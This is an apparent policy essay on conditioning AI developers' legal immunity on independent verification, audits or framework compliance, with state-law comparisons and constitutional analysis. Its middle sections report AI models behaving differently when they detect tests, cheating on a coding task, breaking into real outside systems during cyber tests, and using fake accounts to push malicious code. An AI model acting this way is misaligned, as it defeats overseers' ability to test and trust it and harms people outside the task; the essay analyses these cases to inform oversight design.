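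Virginia decided to study the question first. The General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a legislative commission to report by November 1, 2026 on whether an IVO system was feasible, what it would cost, and whether there were usable ways to measure the risks.

The rules for Connecticut's pilot program are in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a long act that also covers cannabis and fire inspections. FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy* (2026) lists the act as law from May 19, 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) closely resembles Ohio's bill.

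| Measure | Who licenses the verifiers | What they assess | What a developer earns | How a verifier loses its license or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, study law | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Connecticut, pilot law | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | AI models, against risk levels the verifier proposes | Limited use of the verification as evidence in private injury suits | The commissioner may remove it, for example if a harm exposes a serious flaw in its methods |
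| Ohio HB 628, bill | Attorney general | AI models and applications, for licensed risks only | A presumption against liability, which only strong proof of listed misconduct can rebut | The attorney general must revoke the license after a material harm of the kind it checks for, but may let it fix the problem first |
| Minnesota SF 4636, bill | Commissioner of commerce | Same as Ohio | A presumption against liability, with no stated way to rebut it | Same as Ohio, with the commissioner deciding |

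Ohio's presumption is far stronger than the one California considered. To rebut it, the plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. She has to prove that the defendant was reckless or worse (ordinary carelessness isn't enough), misled the IVO, broke a promise to it, hid a newly discovered risk, failed to meet a condition of the verification, or failed to make a required fix. She must also prove that this misconduct caused her injury.

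Suppose a warehouse uses driverless forklifts, and an IVO has verified their software for collision risk. The developer never tested the cameras in low winter sun, although its competitors do. One January morning a forklift hits a visiting truck driver and breaks his leg, and he sues the developer for negligence.

Under California's March 2025 text, the developer wins by showing its certificate. Under the presumption that replaced that text, the driver's expert testifies about the missing test and the jury decides. The jury also decides under the law California passed, though it may hear about an audit.

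In Ohio the driver would probably lose, because skipping the test was careless but perhaps not reckless. He could win if the developer had promised the IVO that it would test the cameras in bright sun. Minnesota's bill does not specify how to rebut its presumption, so a court would have to decide whether the expert's testimony was enough.

A Connecticut jury could hear about the verification if the state had approved the IVO to check for collisions. Fathom calls this "evidentiary support", but the law would also leave the developer worse off in some ways. The developer couldn't use the verification in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency, or to defend against a private claim about a risk outside the approved scope. Without the law, a judge might have admitted the evidence in either situation.

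Under Connecticut's act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom also says that the state sets the safety goals. The state could insist on strict targets, but the act does not set them.

Ohio's rule on revocation could affect developers that did nothing wrong. If an IVO has verified systems from 50 developers and one system causes a material harm of the kind the IVO checks for, the attorney general must revoke the IVO's license unless he decides that the public interest requires giving it a chance to fix the problem. The other 49 developers could then no longer rely on that IVO's verification for new injuries, much as Aristotle's members lost their favorable treatment under the children's privacy law. Connecticut's rule is more sensible because revocation there depends on whether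 the harm exposed a flaw in the IVO's methods.

Ohio's bill might also protect the verifiers. Its presumption applies in any suit over an injury that a verified system caused, and the bill doesn't specify who the defendant must be. If the truck driver sued the IVO for a sloppy inspection, the IVO could claim the presumption too. Most of the listed misconduct involves things a developer does to an IVO, so the driver would probably have to prove that the IVO was reckless. If the legislature doesn't intend this, it should limit the presumption to developers and companies that deploy AI.

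Connecticut's pilot is unlikely to settle whether any of this works. It runs from October 2027 to March 2031, but the state must evaluate it by the end of 2028, according to a bill summary from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The evaluators may learn how many companies joined, but they probably won't see a jury consider a verification, because within those 15 months an IVO would have to win approval and verify a model, the model would have to injure someone, and a court would have to hear the case.

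### Requiring audits without offering immunity

Illinois chose SB 315, an audit law, over the shield in SB 3444. SB 315 applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Assembly committee's account of the bill, written before the governor signed it, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year and provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit.

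The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can read it, while the public gets a summary.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to audit whether they were obeying the law and whether their safety frameworks were adequate. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, and could discipline bad ones and refer problems to the attorney general. The committee's description of the draft mentions no immunity for developers.

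The federal draft is closer than the state bills to what Hadfield and Clark proposed, because it would require companies to buy the service. That requirement would also keep the most careless developers from avoiding certification, as they can when it is voluntary.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which is good evidence that legislators don't have to offer the biggest AI companies immunity to get them to accept audits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay. He compared frontier models to airplanes and said the government should block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards. Smaller companies might need more persuading, because an annual audit that is a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue is a serious one for a start-up with 20 employees.

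The Illinois audit is also narrower than an Ohio verification would be. It mainly checks whether a company obeyed the law and followed its own plan for catastrophic risks. It would not test whether a forklift stops for people. An Ohio IVO would have to measure the risk itself, so offering immunity might lead to a more useful inspection if the IVO did its job well.

Either approach needs competent auditors. In a letter opposing another California bill, four business and technology groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Illinois tells its auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though few such standards exist for AI. California has removed audit requirements from several AI bills in the past two years, and the Assembly committee thought the main obstacle was the lack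 of rules on who may audit and how.

### Following a published framework

A simpler option is to let a company defend itself by showing that it followed a recognized standard, as Ohio does for data breaches. The company needs no certificate or inspection by a licensed body. The usual choice for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. Like NIST's cybersecurity framework, it has no passing score.

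Texas has had a defense of this kind since January 2026. Its AI law bans, among other things, developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company isn't liable if it finds its own violation in certain ways, such as through adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. Following the guidance isn't enough by itself, because the review must also find the violation. The defense also fits poorly with bans that depend on intent, because a company usually knows what it intended without an internal review.

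Colorado's 2024 AI act dealt with discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It gave a company an affirmative defense if it discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. A company that met the act's own requirements also got a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care.

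The state delayed the act until June 30, 2026, then amended it on May 15, according to Mondaq. Companies that had planned to rely on the 2024 defense had to study the revised law, even though that defense had not yet protected anyone.

The Texas defense and the one in Colorado's 2024 act apply only when the state attorney general enforces the AI law, so neither would help the forklift's developer if the truck driver sued. Ohio's data-breach defense does cover private claims.

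### The first year

The work in a developer's first year would depend heavily on which type of law applied.

| Type of law | What the developer would do in its first year | What it would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary verification with a strong presumption (Ohio's bill) | Choose which risks to cover and hire an IVO licensed for them; hand over incident reports and governance plans; make the fixes the IVO orders; report new risks and major changes | Protection from most negligence claims, for those risks only |
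| Voluntary verification used as evidence (California, Connecticut) | Ask its lawyers whether a report is worth having if a plaintiff might use it too; hire an IVO if so; correct what it finds | Something to show a jury |
| Mandatory audit (Illinois) | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it; hire an auditor and open its records; publish a summary of the findings | Compliance with the law, and no immunity |
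| Defense for following a framework (Texas, Colorado's 2024 act) | Compare its practices with NIST's framework and fill the gaps; run adversarial tests; set up a way to receive complaints; keep records of what it finds and fixes | A defense against the state attorney general, but not against injured people |

For a small developer, the framework defense would usually be the cheapest, since its own staff could do most of the work. The Ohio bill would give it much more protection, but an IVO might charge as much to inspect a small company's system as a large one's. A developer of forklift software couldn't get that protection at all if IVOs were licensed only for chatbots.

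## Who would check compliance, and how could the checks fail?

If developers get immunity in return for following best practices, someone has to decide whether they followed them. That could be a judge, one of the developer's own officers, or an inspector the developer hires. All three have done similar work before, and have often done it badly.

### Good faith under subsection (c)(2)

Section 230 already has one condition about conduct, the good-faith requirement for takedowns in subsection (c)(2), and it shows how a condition can prolong a lawsuit. The statute doesn't define good faith, and Brannon and Holmes report that trial courts have used several tests. One judge required the service to believe its stated reason for the takedown. Another thought that ignoring a user's repeated requests for an explanation could be bad faith. A third suggested that enforcing a policy selectively was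 not enough to show bad faith.

In one case, Google removed a company's websites from its search results, calling them "webspam". The company, which helped clients rank higher in searches, alleged that Google's real motive was to stop it from cutting into Google's revenue. The judge found a genuine factual dispute about Google's motive and refused to dismiss the claim under Section 230(c)(2), so the case continued even though Google may have been telling the truth.

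Services have won under (c)(2), for example after suspending accounts or blocking bulk email. But they prefer (c)(1), because showing good faith under (c)(2) can mean paying for discovery, as MacCarthy explained in *Back to the future for Section 230 reform* (2021). If Congress made (c)(1) conditional too, services could no longer rely on it to avoid that expense.

Engine's *Primer* gives lawyers' estimates of the cost of defending a suit over users' posts. A motion to dismiss usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, and sometimes $80,000. A case that goes through discovery costs from $100,000 to more than $500,000. Engine is an advocacy group for start-ups, and most of the lawyers could only guess at the second range. The estimates are also old, although Engine confirmed them as of 2021 in *Startups, Content Moderation, and Section 230*. A dispute over how a company tested an AI model would probably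 cost more, because both sides would need experts.

The best remedy is probably the early hearing that Citron suggested, with limited discovery. Engine's lawyers estimate that limited discovery costs about $30,000 and the legal work on an early motion for summary judgment costs $30,000 to $70,000. The total is roughly two and a half to four times the usual cost of a motion to dismiss, but much less than full discovery can cost.

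Those figures apply only if the question is narrow, such as who wrote a post. Deciding whether a company's whole moderation process was reasonable would take much longer. Congress could keep the hearing short by limiting it to how the company handled the plaintiff's own complaint. Under that limit, Matthew Herrick would have seen what Grindr did with his 100 emails, but not its records on other users.

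### When the company vouches for itself

Self-certification avoids much of the expense of checking compliance, because a judge can quickly read an officer's signed statement. But a company may overstate its compliance to get the immunity, or honestly believe it complies when it doesn't.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside organizations' real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*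 (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

If an Anthropic officer had certified on July 30 that the company had found every such incident, the certificate would have been false, although the officer believed it. The officer would not have been punished under a law like the March 2020 EARN IT Act, which would have punished only knowing falsehoods. A sensible officer would have refused to sign if the law punished any false certificate.

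Some officers might refuse to sign even under the milder rule. Chief executives of American public companies have risked prison since 2002 for knowingly certifying false financial reports, and they keep signing, but they have no choice. An AI company can turn down an optional safe harbor, and its lawyers may advise it to do so if the certificate has to describe how a model will behave, which nobody at the company can fully predict.

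The law could reduce both risks by having the officer certify facts instead of conclusions. The officer would state which logs the company searched, which it left out, and what tools it used. A company that found a mistake could correct it within a fixed time without penalty. The law should also let outsiders ask for a sample of the records, because preparing material for outsiders can expose mistakes. Anthropic found its mistake while preparing material for METR, before METR had reported on anything.

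### Auditors who work for the polluter

Some of the best evidence on paid inspectors comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid the private firm that audited it.

In practice, a plant could buy a report for about $200 to $300, less than it would cost to take the measurements properly, even though the system had good safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports.

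Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one group under the old system. For the other, they made four changes over two years:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, against an average market price of about 24,000;
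- they had engineering colleges make unannounced visits to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the colleges' (52,500 rupees for the more accurate half, and 35,000 for the worst quarter).

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was mostly the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

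Average pollution in the reformed group also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant can bribe its randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the readings, and an audit firm gains customers by being known as lenient if plants still choose their auditors. A legislature that copied only the cheapest change therefore shouldn't expect the same result.

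Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies whose debt they rate often pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. These studies are not experiments, but they suggest that the problem in Gujarat also occurs outside factories and outside India.

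### Who should choose an AI verifier

California's new law bars verifiers' fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the verifier and can hire a more lenient one the next year. Developers also choose their inspectors under Ohio's bill, Connecticut's pilot and Illinois's audit law.

An inspector's contract can also restrict what it publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR worked only from the company's own report and expected different terms in future. The arrangement seems to have done no harm in this case, but a certifier under those terms could not publish a failing grade without its client's permission.

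A scheme modeled on Gujarat would have a state agency collect a flat fee from every developer that wanted a certificate. The agency would assign a qualified verifier at random and pay it enough to do the work properly. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning the verifier, and more accurate verifiers would earn more. The agency, not the developer, would decide what to publish.

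Some of these safeguards would be harder to apply to AI. Random assignment needs several competent verifiers, and Connecticut will approve at most five. If only one of them can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, the agency has nobody else to assign. Repeating a test of an AI model is also harder than taking another water sample. Two teams checking a chatbot's medical advice may get different results because they asked different questions. The second team should therefore rerun some of the original prompts under the same settings, then add its own.

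Developers might also avoid a strict system. Tougher audits did not noticeably drive plants away in Gujarat, where about 70 percent of plants filed an audit in each year under the new system, compared with 74 and then 64 percent under the old one. But those audits were compulsory, and most of the AI schemes that offer immunity are voluntary.

### The model changes and the certificate doesn't

Even an honest verifier can test a product only as it exists on the day of the test. The developer can then rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, or let the model send email, without training a new model. A new model may invalidate the tests themselves as well as the earlier results.

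In November 2026, a researcher tested whether Anthropic's models cheated less on a programming task when told that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of attempts when not told this and 53 percent when told. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task designed to tempt the model to cheat. But a verifier who had found that telling Fable 5.1 about a test barely changed its behavior would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

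The change extends beyond one company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

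A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, counting transcripts in which the model's awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

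Models can behave either better or worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work for OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. A verifier could therefore refuse to certify a safe product because the model had misunderstood the test.

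Experts can disagree about what the same evidence shows. During an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A certificate might be justified if the improvement came from training, but it would mean little if the models had recognized the test.

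A sensible rule would treat failures and passes differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A pass is weaker evidence, so the verifier should support it with samples of the product's ordinary work.

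Gujarat had a similar problem. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. The unannounced visits partly addressed this. For an AI product, the closest equivalent is logs of real use, though the verifier would need a way to read them without exposing customers' private conversations.

### The price of checking again

Few AI verifiers exist yet, so prices for re-certification are hard to find. If a full inspection cost $200,000 and a developer changed its model, prompts or tools 20 times a year, inspecting the product after every change would cost $4 million a year. One full inspection a year, plus a $10,000 automated rerun of the main tests after each change, would cost $400,000. The law could require extra full inspections only for new models and for tools that let the product do something new, such as spend money. Small prompt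 edits could still cause problems, some of which the automated tests would catch.

Anthropic's search gives an idea of the scale of continuous monitoring. A first scan reduced the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. If we assume each review cost ten cents, those reviews would have cost $920,000, and having Claude read every transcript would have cost about $48 million. The transcripts came from tests, training and similar internal work, and customers of a popular chatbot could easily produce more. Sampling would be much cheaper, but it could miss a rare failure.

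The inspector may also have to stop testing. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the Mythos 5 incident and announced on October 1 that it could resume most of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If immunity had depended on one of the paused tests, developers could not have qualified during the pause, however careful they were. A law could extend existing certificates for unchanged products during such a pause, but new products would have to wait or launch without immunity.

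### One late update

Even if the checks worked perfectly, the law would still have to settle what a developer should lose when it fails one. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI tool to check doses. On June 1 the developer discovers that the tool misreads a child's weight if a nurse enters it in pounds. The law gives the developer 30 days to publish this, as the RISE Act would, but the developer publishes it on July 11, ten days late. On July 5 a child gets an overdose because of the fault. The same day, an unrelated error causes the tool to miss a dangerous combination of drugs, and an adult is injured.

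| What a breach costs the developer | The child | The adult | If the delay had hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its protection | Can sue | Can sue | It loses its protection anyway |
| Protection only for harm the delay caused | Can sue, if a notice by July 1 would have prevented the overdose | Cannot sue | It loses nothing |
| A fine for each late day | Cannot sue | Cannot sue | It pays the same fine |

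Losing all protection is a strong deterrent, though less drastic than it sounds, since the adult would still have to prove his case. But his right to sue would exist only because the developer was late in disclosing a fault unrelated to his injury. The rule would also give the developer a strong reason to hide when it found the fault.

Very harsh penalties are also hard to enforce. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit could in theory lose its water and electricity, but in Duflo and colleagues' experiment, between 26 and 36 percent of the plants in each group filed nothing in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that they needed an audit, but others took the risk. A judge who thought losing all immunity was too harsh a penalty for a ten-day delay might rule the delay immaterial, and developers would then learn they could ignore the deadline.

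Limiting the loss of immunity to harm that the delay caused would be fairer, but it might not deter the delay. Suppose publishing on time would cost the developer $100,000 in canceled orders, and the delay has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 million injury. The expected liability is $50,000, so the developer saves money by waiting. A fine of $10,000 a day would add $100,000 over ten days and make waiting cost more than publishing on time, if someone noticed the delay. But a fine alone would leave the child with no claim against the developer.

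The most sensible rule would combine these penalties. The developer would pay a fine for each day the notice was late, and the child could sue unless the developer proved that an earlier notice would have made no difference. The burden of proof would fall on the developer because it knows more about the fault than the child's family does. The developer would lose all its protection only for serious dishonesty, such as falsifying the date it discovered the fault.

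MacCarthy would go further and separate the duties from the immunity. He calls conditional immunity under Section 230 an "ineffective and indirect compliance mechanism" and wants Congress to require good practices directly and have a regulator enforce them. His argument is even stronger for AI developers, who probably have little of that immunity to lose. A law could fine the developer for its late notice without changing the child's existing right to sue.

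## Would the conditions survive a constitutional challenge?

MacCarthy wants Congress to order companies to follow good practices, and courts would have to decide whether that is constitutional. A condition on immunity looks easier to defend. Congress could repeal Section 230 without violating the First Amendment, so some commentators cited by Brannon and Holmes argue that it can attach any terms it likes to the immunity.

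Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government can't withhold a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it never owed them the benefit. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that gave veterans a property tax exemption only if they swore that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court reasoned that denying people the exemption because of what they said in effect penalized them for saying it, and that the state had made the veterans prove their own innocence.

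The government has more freedom to set conditions when it pays for a program. The Supreme Court let it stop federally funded family planning projects from encouraging abortion. But the Court did not let it require groups that received funding to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the program.

These cases are about money, so they fit immunity awkwardly. Trademark registration is a closer comparison. In 2017 the Court struck down a ban on registering disparaging trademarks because it discriminated against a viewpoint. In 2024 it upheld a ban on registering a living person's name without consent, a rule that depends on a trademark's content but not its viewpoint. That ruling relied heavily on the history of trademark law, so it may not help much with Section 230. But a condition that favors one viewpoint is clearly the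 most likely to be struck down.

### Telling platforms how to moderate

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan explained in the majority opinion that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts under its own content rules, and that a state can't interfere just to get a better ideological balance.

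Hawley's 2019 bill would probably fail under *Moody* and *Speiser*. Congress couldn't order a social network to be politically neutral, and the bill would have withdrawn immunity from large companies that weren't. It would also have required those companies to prove their neutrality, a heavy burden for a speaker. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The First Amendment and Section 230* makes a similar objection to conditions that require political balance. The center's own proposal, a duty of care backed by certified practices, is less vulnerable to a challenge because it mostly concerns illegal or harmful conduct.

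Eugene Volokh is more open to neutrality conditions if they are narrow. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he reasons that platforms have a right to choose what they recommend but no complete right to escape defamation liability for it. Congress could therefore offer them extra immunity only for recommendations made in a viewpoint-neutral way. He holds this view tentatively, and his reasoning wouldn't support a bill that put a company's entire immunity at risk.

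Citron's six duties are much safer, because most of them concern material that is already unlawful. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the 2018 sex-trafficking exception, reasoning that the exception withdrew immunity only for speech integral to crime. The word "harassment" is riskier, because people also use it for many lawful insults.

Conditions about procedure, such as providing a reporting form, apply to every kind of post, and Brannon and Holmes think courts are more likely to consider them content-neutral. Such conditions can still be unconstitutional if they are too burdensome. The Justice Department's 2020 draft would have made platforms explain most takedowns. When Florida and Texas required explanations, one appeals court thought the burden was probably unconstitutional and another thought it was permissible. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court told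 both courts to ask whether the requirement unduly burdened the platforms' expression.

Kagan left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Meta, TikTok and Google challenged a California law on personalized feeds for minors, and in August Judge Edward Davila refused to block it (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks him for protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. If other courts agree with Davila, Congress will have more room to set conditions on recommendations than on takedowns.

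### Publishing model cards and system prompts

Disclosure requirements compel speech, but courts are more lenient when the required speech is factual and commercial. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised that losing clients owed no fees to mention that those clients might owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can usually require a seller to state factual, uncontroversial information about its own services if this isn't unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, post notices about the state's free and low-cost services, including abortion. It refused because the notices weren't about the centers' own services and because abortion is controversial.

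The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had made social media companies report how their terms of service defined and dealt with hate speech, disinformation and similar categories, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* describes. The judges thought the law forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects, so the reports were not commercial speech. The law therefore faced strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because it requires a compelling purpose and a measure narrowly tailored to it.

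An AI disclosure law has done better so far. Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

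In March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his opinion. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He applied an intermediate test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He found that xAI had not shown it would probably win, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win once there was more evidence about how useful the summaries are.

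xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief for the other side, which argues that accurate information about a commercial product deserves only relaxed review. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

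The same court had given a strong hint on November 9, in a case about two California climate laws. Judge Nguyen, who also wrote the August ruling on Section 230, held for a divided panel that the state could probably make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. Those facts mattered to investors, and the court credited studies finding that such reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But the state probably could not make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks. The judges objected that a risk assessment requires predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions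 Disclosures in Place* (2026).

A model card that reports a radiology tool's error rates looks much like a company's report of its own emissions. A plan for catastrophic risks is harder to classify because it describes tests the developer ran on its own product but also contains predictions about events that may never happen. A start-up that has to publish the constitution of a model it licenses from a large lab has the same problem as a company reporting its suppliers' emissions, because somebody else holds the information.

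The model specification is the document most open to constitutional challenge under the RISE Act. Most lines in a medical chatbot's system prompt are uncontroversial. But a general chatbot's instructions may define hate speech or explain how to discuss abortion, and the developer could argue that these are opinions, as X did in *X Corp.* The burden is lighter because the developer would only be publishing instructions it had already written, but *X Corp.* also concerned policies that companies already had.

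The RISE Act's better defense is that it is optional. Morrison Foerster reports that the judges in the climate case named incentives for voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive way for California to inform investors. They weren't considering immunity from lawsuits, and *Speiser* shows that an optional benefit can still be coercive. But a developer that keeps its prompt secret under the RISE Act would face the same liability as today, which is hard to call a penalty. Making existing Section 230 immunity depend on publishing the prompt would be easier to attack.

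The bargain also weakens xAI's other argument. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court found no taking of trade secrets when a pesticide company submitted data in return for registration, knowing that the government might disclose it. The Court may soon revisit both the First Amendment test and trade secrets in highly regulated industries, because a drug industry group has raised them in a petition for review of Oregon's price-reporting law (SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026)). In June the Court asked for the federal government's opinion on the petition (Scherer (2026), *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

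### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

Conditions could also control what a model may write. Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. In the Character.AI case, the Florida judge said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. In the Florida State University case, the widow argues that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct.

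In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech and that letting the government decide which answers a model may give would be worse than treating it as speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was less sure in *Moody*, where she wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which posts are hateful.

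Barthold is probably right about most answers to political questions, because readers have a right to receive ideas even if no person composed them. Software that steers a forklift, however, raises no serious speech issue. Even when output is speech, that wouldn't invalidate every safety condition. A requirement that a chatbot refuse to coach a child in suicide restricts speech for a compelling reason, whereas a requirement that it be fair to both political parties would have the same problem as Hawley's bill.

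### When a company searches for the police

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. If a storage company scans its users' files for its own reasons and finds child sexual abuse material, prosecutors can generally use what it found. If the company was acting as the government's agent, a court may treat the scan as a search without a warrant and exclude the evidence, and the user who stored the images might then go free.

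*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how a private organization can count as part of the government under the Fourth Amendment. AOL's filter matched one image attached to Walter Ackerman's email with a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email unopened to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments. Judge Neil Gorsuch, then on the Tenth Circuit, held that the center was a governmental entity because Congress had given it special duties and powers over this material, and that even if it wasn't, it had acted as a government agent. He also held that opening the email was a search that went beyond what AOL had done.

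Gorsuch did not hold that AOL was a government agent. Federal law requires companies to report such material when they know of it but not to look for it, and courts have generally treated their scanning as private. That could change if immunity depended on scanning. A defendant would argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf, and a later warrant based on the scan might not make the evidence admissible.

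The usual reply is that a company can turn down the immunity, so its scanning remains voluntary. The Supreme Court looked past that label in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules allowed railroads to give workers certain drug and alcohol tests but did not require them. The Court still held that the Fourth Amendment applied, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing, made its preference for testing plain and claimed a right to the results. (It then upheld the tests for the sake of railway safety, a reason that would be hard to reuse for searches meant to catch criminals.)

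Suppose a storage company expects to lose $50 million in lawsuits without immunity, and scanning costs it $1 million. The government hasn't ordered it to scan but has made refusing very expensive, and the existing reporting duty gives the government the results. That looks a lot like *Skinner*. The March 2020 EARN IT Act was vulnerable on this point because its best practices had to cover identifying exploitation. If a law instead rewarded companies for having a reporting form and reviewing complaints promptly, a company that also scanned would be doing so for its own reasons.

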